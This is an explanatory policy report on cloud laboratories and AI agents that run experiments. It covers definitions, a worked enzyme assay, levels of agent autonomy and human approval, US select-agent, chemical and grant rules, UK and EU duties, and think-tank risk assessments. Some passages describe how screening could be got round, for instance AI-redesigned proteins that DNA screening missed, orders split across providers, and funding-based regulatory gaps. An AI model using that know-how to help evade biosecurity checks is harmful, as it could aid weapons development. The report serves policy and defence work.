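# Regulating Cloud Laboratories and AI Agents That Run Experiments

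## What are cloud labs and AI science agents?

A cloud laboratory, or cloud lab, is a highly automated laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers. The customer describes an experiment in software, the lab's machines and technicians carry it out, and the lab returns the results over the internet. AI science agents are AI systems that plan experiments and act through tools such as ordering systems and laboratory equipment. They have begun to write experiment descriptions for cloud labs too. Supporters of both technologies expect faster and cheaper research. Others have proposed new rules, because a laboratory that works remotely for strangers might help one of them develop a biological or chemical weapon.

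### Cloud labs and their neighbours

The US government defines cloud labs in the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), in which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy set conditions on how federally funded researchers buy made-to-order DNA and RNA. The framework describes a cloud lab as a "highly automated research laboratory" with a range of analytical and synthesis capabilities across the life sciences, which users can operate remotely "by specifying experimental protocols via software". A protocol is the ordered set of instructions for an experiment. This definition excludes a single remotely controlled instrument, which lacks the range of capabilities, and a laboratory that takes orders by telephone rather than through software.

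The definition appears in a list of unconventional suppliers of DNA and RNA, so the framework covers a cloud lab only when the lab makes and distributes genetic material. The definition is still useful, although an executive order of May 2025 requires federal agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to a notice on ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US government web page.

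A self-driving laboratory is an automated laboratory whose software uses the results of each experiment to choose the next. In *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (2025), Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, who work with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found no generally accepted definition of "self-driving lab" or "cloud lab". Some people treat the terms as synonyms, while others reserve "self-driving" for laboratories where AI plans experiments, runs them, analyses the results and repeats the cycle. The three researchers use "cloud lab" for any laboratory that offers modular automated work as a service.

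"Cloud" describes how the customer reaches the laboratory, and "self-driving" describes what picks the next experiment. A lab can be one without the other, as with a self-driving lab that only its university's staff can use, or a cloud lab that works through a customer's fixed list of tests. A self-driving lab can also be built on a cloud lab. Arias and Taylor, in *Scientific Discovery at the Press of a Button*, point out that self-driving labs have mostly depended on expensive custom-built hardware, which ties each of them to a narrow set of experiments. A team that rented a cloud lab would need to write only the software.

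Biofoundries and contract research organizations are older kinds of business that resemble cloud labs. A biofoundry is a centralized, automated facility for engineering and manufacturing biological systems. According to Arias and Taylor, biofoundries automate particular segments of biomanufacturing, whereas a cloud lab aims to offer a whole laboratory. A contract research organization sells research and development services to life-science companies, typically for drug development and clinical trials. Its customers usually give it a problem to solve rather than a program to run.

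These categories overlap in commerce. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026), a biotechnology company in Boston, launched its Ginkgo Cloud Lab in March 2026 and offered access through its "contract research services". By November, when Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) reported its third-quarter results, it was advertising the service to drug makers as an alternative to overseas contract research organizations. A rule that applied only to services called "cloud labs" would be easy to escape by changing the name, so drafters would do better to describe the activity.

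Cloud labs still rely on human staff. Arias and Taylor, who moved part of their research on DNA nanotechnology to a platform run by the company Emerald Cloud Lab, describe human operators working alongside automated instruments, because some procedures have no automated version and some machines do not connect with one another. Ireland (2022), in *What are Cloud Labs?*, also found technicians doing what the robots could not. This helps regulators to a limited extent, because someone on the premises still handles at least some of the material.

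### One experiment, from account to result

Suppose a biochemist wants to know how well an enzyme works. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and the substance it acts on is its substrate. The standard test mixes a fixed amount of enzyme with different amounts of substrate and measures how fast the product appears. For many enzymes the rate *v* follows the formula

*v* = *V*max × [S] / (*K*m + [S])

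where [S] is the concentration of substrate, *V*max is the enzyme's top speed and *K*m is the concentration at which it reaches half that speed. Eight concentrations, each tested three times, fill 24 small wells on a plastic plate. The biochemist wants two numbers out of it, *V*max and *K*m.

**Opening an account.** The provider, the organization that operates the cloud lab, generally asks for personal details, a company or university affiliation and payment information, according to Brockmann and colleagues. The biochemist applies, and the provider decides whether to accept. This is the natural point for customer screening, which checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the work. Its value depends on whether the provider can confirm what the customer says, which Brockmann and colleagues doubt. They expect screening to hinder a non-state group more than a government,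 which could use a genuine university or research institute to hide a covert program.

**Writing the protocol.** The customer makes the scientific choices. On Emerald's platform, as Arias and Taylor describe it, each laboratory procedure is a function call, a line of code that names an operation and its settings. The enzyme test would need calls to dispense the liquids, hold the plate at a set temperature and measure the colour or fluorescence of each well at intervals. The platform's software converts the calls into detailed instructions and schedules them around the available reagents and instruments. On Ginkgo's service, the customer instead submits a protocol written in ordinary language, and an AI agent named EstiMate reports whether the company's machines can run it and at what price.

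Either way, the provider has a written plan before the experiment starts. A DNA seller sees only the sequence ordered, not the experiment it is for. A rule could require protocol screening at this point, which would check whether the experiment as a whole could serve a dangerous purpose. The provider already has to check whether the experiment is feasible, so it could check for safety at the same stage. But a protocol records what the customer wants done, not why. The biochemist's plate would look much the same whether the enzyme was meant for a detergent or a medicine. Brockmann and colleagues see few warning signs for a provider to go by beyond the pathogens, toxins and chemicals that governments already list, especially when the work involves a new one that isn't listed.

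**Supplying the samples.** The biochemist can post the enzyme to the lab, have another company deliver it, or use materials the provider keeps in stock. To identify what is in a tube that arrives, the provider has to test it or rely on the label. If the biochemist orders a gene to make the enzyme, the DNA company may carry out synthesis screening, which checks whether the sequence is dangerous and the buyer is legitimate. If a sample crosses a border, the sender may need an export licence. Using the provider's own stock avoids both steps, so only the provider is in a position to ask the biochemist questions.

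Once the plate is in the queue, the provider's software times the steps, robots and operators carry them out, and the customer waits. In an automated laboratory, the system records every action and all the data, which Brockmann and colleagues consider useful evidence for a later investigation. A rule could set how long the provider must keep those records, or require someone on site with the power to stop a run. The customer sees less than they would at the bench, and Arias and Taylor were surprised at how hard this was to get used to. Trained researchers habitually make many small checks as they work. A remote user loses these checks unless somebody writes a substitute into the procedure, such as a pressure reading that shows whether a pipette moved its liquid.

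**Adjustment during the run.** Many cloud labs show the data in near-real time and let the user change the set-up or send further instructions. Suppose the first measured reaction rates barely differ because every substrate concentration on the plate is far above *K*m, so the biochemist asks for a second plate with more dilute substrate. This is a routine change, but the provider is now running something other than the protocol it accepted. If a rule required screening only at the start, a customer could get a harmless plan approved and then depart from it in small steps. A stricter rule would require changes to be screened too, which would slow the work, and it would have to define how large a change must be to need screening.

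**Return of data or products.** The provider compiles a report for the customer to download and sometimes ships physical products back. For the enzyme test, the customer needs only the report. The provider stores the data and could in principle examine them before release, though it would need to understand them. Governments can require a licence to send some goods and technical information abroad, but when the customer uses the provider's materials and wants only data, there is no shipment for customs to inspect. Brockmann and colleagues add that much of what a cloud lab produces is early-stage research, which could fall under the basic-science exemption in export rules.

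### What an AI agent adds

In all of this, a person did the customer's share of the work, but an AI science agent can take over much of it. The agent is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, connected to outside tools. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, reports that such connections have become much easier to build within a year, thanks to shared standards like the Model Context Protocol, which lets one agent reach many tools and data sources (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026).

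Writing the protocol is the most familiar task an agent can take on. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues mention an agent that learned a cloud lab's scripting language from the documentation. How much of the thinking the AI does can vary widely, even within one company. Scientists at Ginkgo normally give their AI agents very specific instructions, which Riddle (2026), in *Researchers are building AI-powered robot labs. What does this mean for science?*, compares to handing over a recipe. In an experiment with OpenAI, they asked the model to write the recipe itself. An agent with access to a purchasing account can also order the materials. It can also read the results and choose the next run, which makes adjustment the main part of the work rather than an occasional correction. If the biochemist had delegated the enzyme test, the agent could have noticed the flat curve at midnight and queued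 the diluted plate before anyone woke up.

A cloud lab provider accepts a person as the account holder, but the instructions may come from software acting in that person's name. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues call identity and delegated authorization the most-cited obstacle to linking agents with research facilities. An agent needs permission to act for a scientist across institutions, but nobody wants it to hold broad credentials that last for months.

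The amount of control a person keeps differs across three arrangements. An AI that only *advises* proposes the eight concentrations, and the biochemist decides whether to use them and submits the protocol. An AI that *acts after approval* prepares the run in the provider's system, but the run doesn't start until a named person releases it. An AI that *acts within preset limits* submits runs on its own as long as they stay within limits a person set beforehand, such as this enzyme, these reagents, these temperatures and no more than five plates.

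The safeguard depends on how the agent is supervised. If a person must approve each request, safety relies on that person's attention, which may fade by the fortieth request. Preset limits are only as good as the choice of limits, and they may have been chosen for a purpose other than safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes the companies' experiments, in which an automatic check tested whether each of the model's designs was scientifically sound and whether the machines could physically carry it out. Such a check prevents wasted plates, but it would stop a dangerous experiment only if the experiment was also badly designed.

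Researchers also rank these systems by the kind of work they do. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues use three levels: a *tool* executes well-defined tasks under direct supervision, an *analyst* conducts analysis within boundaries that people set, and a *scientist* forms hypotheses and proposes new lines of inquiry. A system's level does not determine how freely it can act. A system at the scientist level might only give advice, while a simple optimizer may run plates all night without human approval. For laboratory rules, freedom to act seems more useful to regulate, because an experiment can cause physical harm only if a person or a system starts it.

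AI agents are still used fairly cautiously in practice. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite a study of agents deployed in science and other fields, which found that most ran only a handful of steps before a person intervened. As of July 2026, they knew of no verified case of an agent making a genuinely new discovery and confirming it by experiment from end to end. Ginkgo's founders say in Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) that people still have to supply the right questions and constraints in their own laboratory.

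### The misuse concern and its limits

The features that attract honest customers also cause concern. Someone without a laboratory or bench skills could rent some of the capacity they lack, and an AI agent might help with the planning. Brockmann and colleagues think a state with a small research team could extend its capacity considerably, and that a non-state group could need fewer qualified people and leave less evidence. But they limit the likely contribution to the development and testing stages of a weapons program. Production in quantity and effective delivery remain hard, and they consider it highly unlikely that anyone could make a chemical or biological agent on a military scale in a cloud lab without detection, although small amounts might pass unnoticed among other products. The user also still needs the skill to define the experiment properly and understand where it is likely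 to fail. That assessment dates from May 2025, and parts of it may become outdated sooner than others. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues found that agents had become markedly better at multi-step reasoning and tool use in the year to July 2026, while robotics and sample handling had advanced more slowly. Better agents could reduce the need for expertise in planning and troubleshooting, but they do much less to remove the obstacles to production and delivery.

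## Which existing rules already apply to a cloud lab?

A US cloud lab must follow the same laws as any other laboratory. The laws meant to control dangerous biology and chemistry apply when a lab holds a listed pathogen or toxin, when it handles chemicals listed under the Chemical Weapons Convention, or when the work or the institution receives federal research money. A provider that runs a privately funded experiment on unlisted materials has far fewer duties, whether the instructions come from a regular customer, a stranger or an AI agent.

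### Listed pathogens and toxins

The strictest US rules cover select agents, the pathogens and toxins that only registered entities may possess, use or transfer. They include the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. *Registration and related security risk assessments*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires a certificate from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and, for some agents, approval from the Department of Agriculture as well. Counsel Stack's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* outlines a parallel regulation for plant pathogens, with sections on security, restricted experiments, transfers, records and inspections.

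To register, a lab must appoint a Responsible Official, who oversees compliance. The Attorney General then carries out a security risk assessment, a kind of background check, on that official, the company, and anyone who owns at least half of it or manages its work with the agents. Before issuing a certificate, HHS can also inspect the lab or require it to submit its security, biosafety and emergency plans.

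The certificate covers one physical location, specific agents and specific activities, for at most three years. This would be awkward for a cloud lab, whose customers expect to choose from a wide range of experiments. Suppose a lab had permission to test disinfectants on a bacterium and a customer wanted to alter the bacterium's genes. The Responsible Official would have to apply for an amendment, and the lab could not start the work until the government approved it. Officials therefore learn in advance what kinds of work a lab will do under the select agent program, but not what each customer orders.

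The program also vets people. The eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* bars anyone from having access to a select agent without approval from HHS or the Department of Agriculture, again after a security risk assessment. The government can refuse, for example, anyone it reasonably suspects of involvement in terrorism or of acting for a foreign power. Everyone with access must also have suitable training or experience.

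It is unclear how this applies to a remote customer. Under the regulation, a person has access if they possess the agent, which includes the "ability to carry, use, or manipulate" it, or if they can gain possession. The regulation does not mention remote operation. A broad reading would require approval for a customer who directs a robot arm, since they are manipulating the agent, while a narrow reading would require it only for staff who can physically reach the agent. The narrow reading seems to fit the text better, because manipulation appears there as an example of possession, and a customer whose instructions the provider can refuse does not possess the agent. But the separate registration rule covers "use" as well as possession, so a customer might still be using the agent in the legal sense.

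If the narrow reading is right, the government checks the technician who loads the sample but may never check the person who designed the experiment. An AI agent cannot get its own approval, because the access rule applies to individuals, who have to submit personal information for a background check. A registered lab that let an agent run experiments would still need approved staff around the material, and would have to settle with the government whether the person directing the agent needed approval too.

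### Scheduled chemicals

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and lists toxic chemicals and their ingredients in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, including nerve agents, while Schedules 2 and 3 contain those with more industrial uses. Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the treaty to private facilities, and Commerce Department regulations specify which facilities must declare their activities and accept international inspectors.

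Most of these duties depend on quantity. A laboratory that makes Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes generally has to declare them only if it makes more than 100 grams in total per year. The threshold is one tonne for most Schedule 2 chemicals and 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals. These thresholds make sense for a treaty mainly concerned with military production, but a cloud lab that dispenses drops of liquid onto plastic plates could operate for years without reaching them.

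A customer who wants data on a chemical may need only a tiny sample, too small to require a declaration, so the declaration rules are a poor way to detect suspicious experiments. They also depend on the schedules, which don't include every toxic chemical that someone could invent. The toxins ricin and saxitoxin are on both Schedule 1 and the select agent list, so both sets of rules apply to them. Criminal law also forbids work on chemical weapons at any scale, including with unlisted chemicals.

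### Biosafety rules that come with federal grants

For biological work that involves no select agent, most federal oversight comes with research grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, makes compliance with its *NIH Guidelines* a condition of its awards. The guidelines apply to institutions that receive NIH support and conduct research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that scientists have recombined or made artificially (NIH, 2026). Each institution must register an Institutional Biosafety Committee to review this research. It must also report significant accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days, and more serious exposures immediately.

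NIH now wants to replace the guidelines. The draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover a wider range of biological hazards, including toxins and naturally occurring microbes that cause human disease. Any institution that receives NIH funding would have to follow it, even for research that someone else pays for. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

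NIH's draft policy would require institutions to ensure compliance for research "conducted at or sponsored by" them. A university with NIH funding would still be covered if it paid a cloud lab to do the work, because it would be sponsoring the research. The duty would fall on the university, not directly on a provider with no NIH money of its own. NIH asked commenters how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions outside the policy, which suggests that it doesn't expect the draft to bind them.

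The draft would also let one member or a small group from a biosafety committee approve specified low-risk work, including research with well-characterized cell lines, which the full committee currently has to review. The change would probably help researchers who want to send routine experiments to a cloud lab, since a slow review can easily cancel out the time that automation saves.

### What changed after the May 2025 executive order

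A different set of federal policies deals with dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but could also help someone cause harm. In 2024 the government combined these policies with its policy on experiments that could make pathogens more capable of causing a pandemic. The combined policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it.

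The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) told agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the order covered changes that make a pathogen or toxin more harmful. It gave officials 120 days to write the replacement policy and 180 days to develop a strategy for research without federal funding and propose any new law the strategy needed.

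The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment and recreating an extinct one. Research that might produce one of these outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and can receive federal money only after an independent body has reviewed it and recommended that it go ahead.

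Earlier rules relied heavily on lists of named pathogens, but the new policy can apply to any biological agent if the experiment could have the specified results. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, warns that institutions will need defensible ways to tell "dangerous" research from "potentially" dangerous research, since they can't rely on a list of pathogens to decide. The broader scope is useful for cloud labs, where a customer could request a worrying change to an organism that isn't on any list. However, the policy requires more expert judgment than a list does and would be harder to apply with software.

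Before applying for money, a project's lead scientist must state in writing whether the research meets either definition. If it might, they assess the risks with a review committee at their institution, and the case can then go to the independent body. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said their work was not dangerous. Audits give scientists a reason to be careful, but most of these statements will still depend on their honesty and judgment.

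The duty continues after the grant arrives. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead scientist must stop it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. This would be difficult in a cloud lab if an AI agent chose the next experiment overnight. The scientist would need a way to notice the change and stop the run, such as an alert that pauses the queue. The policy leaves such arrangements to scientists and institutions, and it does not mention cloud, remote or automated laboratories.

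The policy generally allows purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents. Its restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the biological agent in a laboratory. An AI agent could therefore design an organism without triggering them, but a federally funded scientist who planned to have a cloud lab build it would have to assess the project. The policy also sets up an interagency group to monitor developments involving both AI and biology.

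Institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. They may also face claims under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. The rules are still being implemented. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept projects already flagged as potentially dangerous paused until NIH sets its own requirements. One section of the policy requires agencies to issue guidance by 17 November 2026, but another gives them until mid-January 2027. Institutions also have until mid-January to set up their review committees.

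### When the provider itself is bound

A cloud lab's obligations under the July 2026 policy depend heavily on whether it receives federal life-science funding of its own. The policy's definition of a research institution includes any company that conducts life-science research. A cloud lab that meets this definition and receives federal life-science funding must evaluate all the life-science research at its facility, including work for private customers. Each year, it must also report to its main federal funding agency any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research that others fund.

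The policy comes close to imposing a duty to screen experiments. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research but doesn't ban the same research when a private customer pays, though it strongly encourages institutions to prevent and stop such work. An annual report could also reach the government months after an experiment had finished, too late to prevent any harm.

Many providers may have no federal grant themselves but sell services to universities that do. Federal grant rules distinguish a subrecipient, which carries out part of a funded project and takes on the grant's conditions, from a contractor, which sells similar services to many customers and usually doesn't take on those conditions. A standard cloud lab order looks more like a contractor's work, but a provider that helped design the research and shared responsibility for its results might count as a subrecipient.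 If the provider is a contractor, the university has to make sure the outsourced work follows the rules, and it could write the necessary duties into its contract.

The policy largely does not cover research that involves no federally funded institution. The U.S. government "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent procedures, and warned that not doing so could affect their eligibility for future grants and contracts. This may influence companies that hope to win federal work, but others have less reason to comply. According to a footnote, stopping dangerous gain-of-function research across all US entities would require "additional statutory action".

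The executive order's strategy for privately funded research was due by 1 November 2025. The July 2026 policy instead describes a working group that will explore possible rules and legislation, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described it that way on 17 November. The new federal policy on synthesis screening is similarly limited, binding only people and organizations that take federal research money (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

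In October 2026 the Treasury Department proposed a rule restricting US investment in certain foreign technology businesses. Its list of prohibited technologies includes hardware, robotics and software for automated experiments, "including laboratory automation or cloud lab infrastructure", according to the National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*. The rule could stop an American investor from funding such a business abroad, but it would not govern which experiments a US provider must refuse.

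### The UK and the EU

In the UK and the EU, the organization that runs the laboratory has important duties, regardless of who pays for the experiment. The EU's Directive 2000/54/EC protects workers from biological agents. It requires employers to assess the risks and to notify the national authority before first using agents that cause human disease. Directive 2009/41/EC covers genetically modified micro-organisms. Whoever is responsible for the work must assess it, place it in one of four risk classes and notify the authority before first using the premises for it. Work in the two highest classes also requires the authority's consent.

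In Great Britain, the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002 and the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 impose similar duties. The UK's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 also has rules that resemble the US select agent program in some respects. Occupiers of premises must notify the government before they keep or use listed pathogens and toxins. The police can then ask who has access and require better security.

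A British or European provider would therefore have to find out which organism a private customer wanted to use, and whether the experiment modified it. US funding rules don't guarantee that a provider would learn this. But the workplace and genetic modification rules mainly address accidents. A risk assessment covers what could happen if the organism infected a worker or escaped, but a malicious customer's experiment could be safe for the staff. Some experiments, such as tests on purified proteins, may involve neither an infectious agent nor a modified organism.

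### Three orders

Three hypothetical orders show how these rules work. In the first, a company asks a cloud lab to test a disinfectant on a virulent strain of the anthrax bacterium. The select agent rules apply however the work is funded. An unregistered US provider must refuse the order, and a registered one must check that its certificate covers this agent and this activity. Only approved staff may have access to the bacterium, and whoever ships it must also be registered.

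In the second case, a university scientist with an NIH grant asks a cloud lab to make variants of a virus and compare how well they grow in human cells. The provider does not have to register, because the virus is not a select agent. The scientist has to consider whether the variants could spread more easily or infect new hosts, and the university's biosafety committee has to review the genetic work. If the project counts as potentially dangerous, it also needs the independent federal review before it can receive funding.

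The third order comes from a start-up that wants the same experiment with the same virus, but neither it nor the provider has federal funding. In the United States, the select agent, scheduled chemical and grant rules don't require anyone to review this experiment. Criminal and export laws still apply, as do ordinary laws such as those on worker safety and waste.

| Order | Duties on a US provider | Duties on a US customer | Duties on a provider in the UK or EU |
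|---|---|---|---|
| Disinfectant test on the anthrax bacterium, with any funding | Hold a certificate for the agent, site and activity; give access only to approved staff | Register if holding or shipping the bacterium; unclear if only sending instructions | Assess the risk and notify the authorities |
| Variants of an unlisted virus, with an NIH grant | Usually none under the grant rules, unless the provider is a subrecipient or has federal life-science funding of its own | Assess the project and obtain biosafety approval; obtain federal review if it is potentially dangerous | Assess the genetic modification work; notify the authority or obtain consent, depending on the risk |
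| The same variants, with private money and no federally funded institution | None under the select agent, chemical or grant rules | None under those rules | The same as for the grant-funded order |

The second and third orders carry the same biological risk, yet US rules treat them very differently because of who pays. If the provider had a federal life-science grant, it would have to evaluate the start-up's experiment and perhaps report it. A provider could avoid that duty by turning down federal research money. The current rules may therefore put the heaviest burden on cloud labs that work closely with the government, while a provider with only private customers can run the same experiment without a review.

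## How have governments and think tanks described the risk since 2023?

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Laboratories in the cloud* warned in 2019 that cloud labs would make it easier for a wider range of people to misuse biology. When governments turned to AI and biological weapons in 2023, they worried mainly about chatbots and made-to-order DNA. Security researchers then began to describe cloud labs as a way for people to hire laboratory skills they lack, and by 2026 some were warning about labs that AI agents could run without human help. The evidence has changed less than these descriptions, since most of it still comes from tests of AI models and DNA screening and very little comes from cloud labs.

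### Chatbots and DNA orders

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told a congressional hearing that within two to three years AI might "greatly widen the range of actors" able to carry out a large-scale biological attack. That autumn Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, feared that little time remained before AI transformed what bioterrorists could do. Vice President Kamala Harris said AI-designed bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examined these warnings in *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) and concluded that AI had so far made only a marginal difference to biological risk.

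President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, used federal research money to influence how scientists buy DNA. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* notes that executive orders from both Biden and Trump tied federal funding to the use of suppliers that screen DNA orders. The 2024 framework that followed Biden's order covered cloud labs only as possible suppliers of DNA or RNA.

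The focus on DNA continued under the Trump administration, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 also included synthesis screening, according to Transformer. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, published by CSIS, another Washington think tank, praises the plan for treating investment in biosecurity as essential to national security.

### Laboratory skill for hire

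Cloud labs got more attention in April 2024, when the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, held a two-day workshop on AI and automated biology. The Defense Department and a congressional commission on biotechnology sponsored it. *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology* (2024) records the views of individual speakers at the workshop, which the Academies did not adopt.

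D.J. Kleinbaum of Emerald Cloud Lab told the workshop that his company vets both users and experiments, partly to catch biosecurity problems. Five years earlier, by contrast, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had written that a provider did not necessarily know what its customers were running. Kleinbaum was describing only his own company, so his account doesn't show how carefully other providers check. But a provider like Emerald does receive a full written protocol, so if it doesn't know what an experiment is for, that may be because nobody has read the protocol with safety in mind.

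Many people at the workshop wanted more automated laboratories. Theresa Good of the National Science Foundation called access to infrastructure, including robotic equipment, an essential driver of innovation. Some participants proposed free access to cloud labs as a "grand challenge" for the next decade. Free access would make screening harder because it would bring in many users who are new to the provider. Joe Buccina, from the sponsoring commission, worried both that AI might help someone develop a harmful biological agent and that other countries might overtake the United States. People who see cloud labs as national research infrastructure consider slow growth a security risk too.

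In August 2024, CNAS argued that a cloud lab could let a non-state group outsource some of the experimental expertise it lacks for a biological attack. Such groups have attempted these attacks before, with limited success because the work is so complex. CNAS added that most cloud labs screen orders for malicious activity but some don't, so a customer refused by one lab could try another.

CNAS advised policymakers to monitor four developments, including how far cloud labs and lab automation reduce the need for experimental expertise. It also called for stronger screening immediately. It found that experts disagreed about the underlying danger. Some argued that building, storing and spreading a biological weapon is far harder than most people realize, and pointed to the lack of major attacks in recent decades. More pessimistic experts pointed to experiments in which scientists had built powerful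 viruses from commercially available inputs.

In April 2025 RAND, a US research organization, published an overview of 15 cloud labs around the world. According to RAND's *terrorism risk management* page, the paper also discussed how the technology could help bad actors develop and spread chemical or biological weapons. A month later SIPRI (2025) published the paper by Brockmann and colleagues, which treats cloud labs as a challenge for export controls.

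In August 2026, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) made a stronger version of the argument about skill in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center. They wrote that cloud labs and contract research organizations bypass the tacit knowledge (practical know-how learned at the bench and hard to write down) that has historically limited biological weapons development. The report cites RAND's 2025 paper for this claim, so the two publications are not independent evidence for it.

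Cloud labs reduce the need for some skills but still require others. Their robots can measure out liquids more reliably than a beginner. But Kleinbaum told the National Academies workshop that customers must plan every step in advance and cannot adjust the experiment while it runs, which he considered a major reason more scientists hadn't adopted cloud labs. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted that troubleshooting is often the trickiest part of an experiment, and a customer still has to understand the biology to do it. A novice's experiment could therefore be carried out well and still fail for reasons the novice doesn't understand.

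AI might fill that gap, and this is the best reason to consider the two technologies together. In 2024 CNAS was particularly concerned about AI systems' growing ability to work out why an experiment had failed. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues review three studies of "uplift", meaning the extra ability that a person gains from using an AI system:

- In a RAND study from 2024, teams planned biological attacks with or without a chatbot. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were, but they used models that are now long out of date.
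- A 2025 laboratory study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory produced results consistent with an improvement in practical skills, but its sample size was only ten.
- In a 2026 trial, novices with access to a chatbot were 4.16 times more accurate than novices who had only the internet. The tasks were computer exercises such as multiple-choice questions and coding problems.

The Harvard team concludes that AI can greatly reduce the barriers to information, but that hands-on skill remains a significant barrier in the laboratory. Cloud labs matter to their case because they might supply that skill. By their account, none of the three studies tested whether a novice with a chatbot could complete a difficult experiment through a cloud lab. That experiment would show much more about the risk than another test of virology questions, and researchers could run it with harmless organisms.

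### A checkpoint between design and material

Cloud labs have also been described as a place where digital designs become physical. Someone with a dangerous design on a computer still has to turn it into DNA, a protein or an organism before it can harm anyone, and few people can do this without buying something from a company. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science made this point at the National Academies workshop, and argued that widespread customer screening and universal sequence screening would help secure the "digital-to-physical transition".

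The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US advisory group now based at the Atlantic Council think tank, took a similar view in July 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called for investment in screening and monitoring DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories, benchtop DNA synthesizers and other places "where digital designs could become physical biological material".

The commission's evidence is about AI models and DNA screening. The commission cites trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote much stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons with access to a leading AI model. It also cites research from late 2025 in which AI tools redesigned dangerous proteins so that they kept their function but most commercial screening programs missed their genetic sequences. These findings suggest that DNA screening needs improvement and should be backed up by other checks.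 They don't show how often a dangerous request reaches a cloud lab or whether the lab would notice.

The idea of a checkpoint fits some cloud lab work better than others. A lab that builds a gene or an organism from a customer's file turns a design into material, much as a DNA supplier does. If a lab only tests samples and returns a spreadsheet, the customer receives no material but could still learn which of 50 designs works best. Alexanian's proposals covered this case too, because she listed sequence screening separately from the identification of worrying automated experiments, which for a cloud lab would mean screening protocols.

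In its August 2026 strategy, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, RAND (2026) proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, arguing that no single safeguard would be enough. Three would restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, one would expand the screening of products and customers, two would detect misuse, and three would deter attacks through early warning, attribution and a fast response to outbreaks. RAND's announcement does not mention cloud labs, but some of the reasoning applies to them.

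Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* describes RAND's point about combining weak signals. Someone might question several AI models, approach several DNA suppliers and buy materials from different vendors. Each contact would look ambiguous on its own, and only somebody who could see them all would notice the pattern. A customer could divide an experiment among cloud labs in the same way, and each provider might screen its own part carefully and still find nothing to refuse.

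Steph Guerra, the strategy's lead author, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*) that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she described getting information from a model as one small step on a long pathway. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She added that it is very hard to test the risk from beginning to end, so researchers rely on snapshots of individual steps.

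The scale of disaster that researchers have in mind also affects how important cloud labs seem. In a RAND podcast (2026), Guerra's interviewer described RAND's strategy as being about events at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic. SIPRI and the earlier RAND paper looked at chemical as well as biological weapons. A cloud lab might contribute little to a catastrophe of the scale RAND considers and still help someone make a small amount of a toxic chemical, a risk that a policy aimed only at pandemics could miss.

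### AI agents in the laboratory

At the National Academies workshop in 2024, Kleinbaum placed cloud labs about midway between traditional laboratories and labs that AI would run entirely. He said that software controlled the facility but people designed the experiments, and he expected AI to take on more of the design and management.

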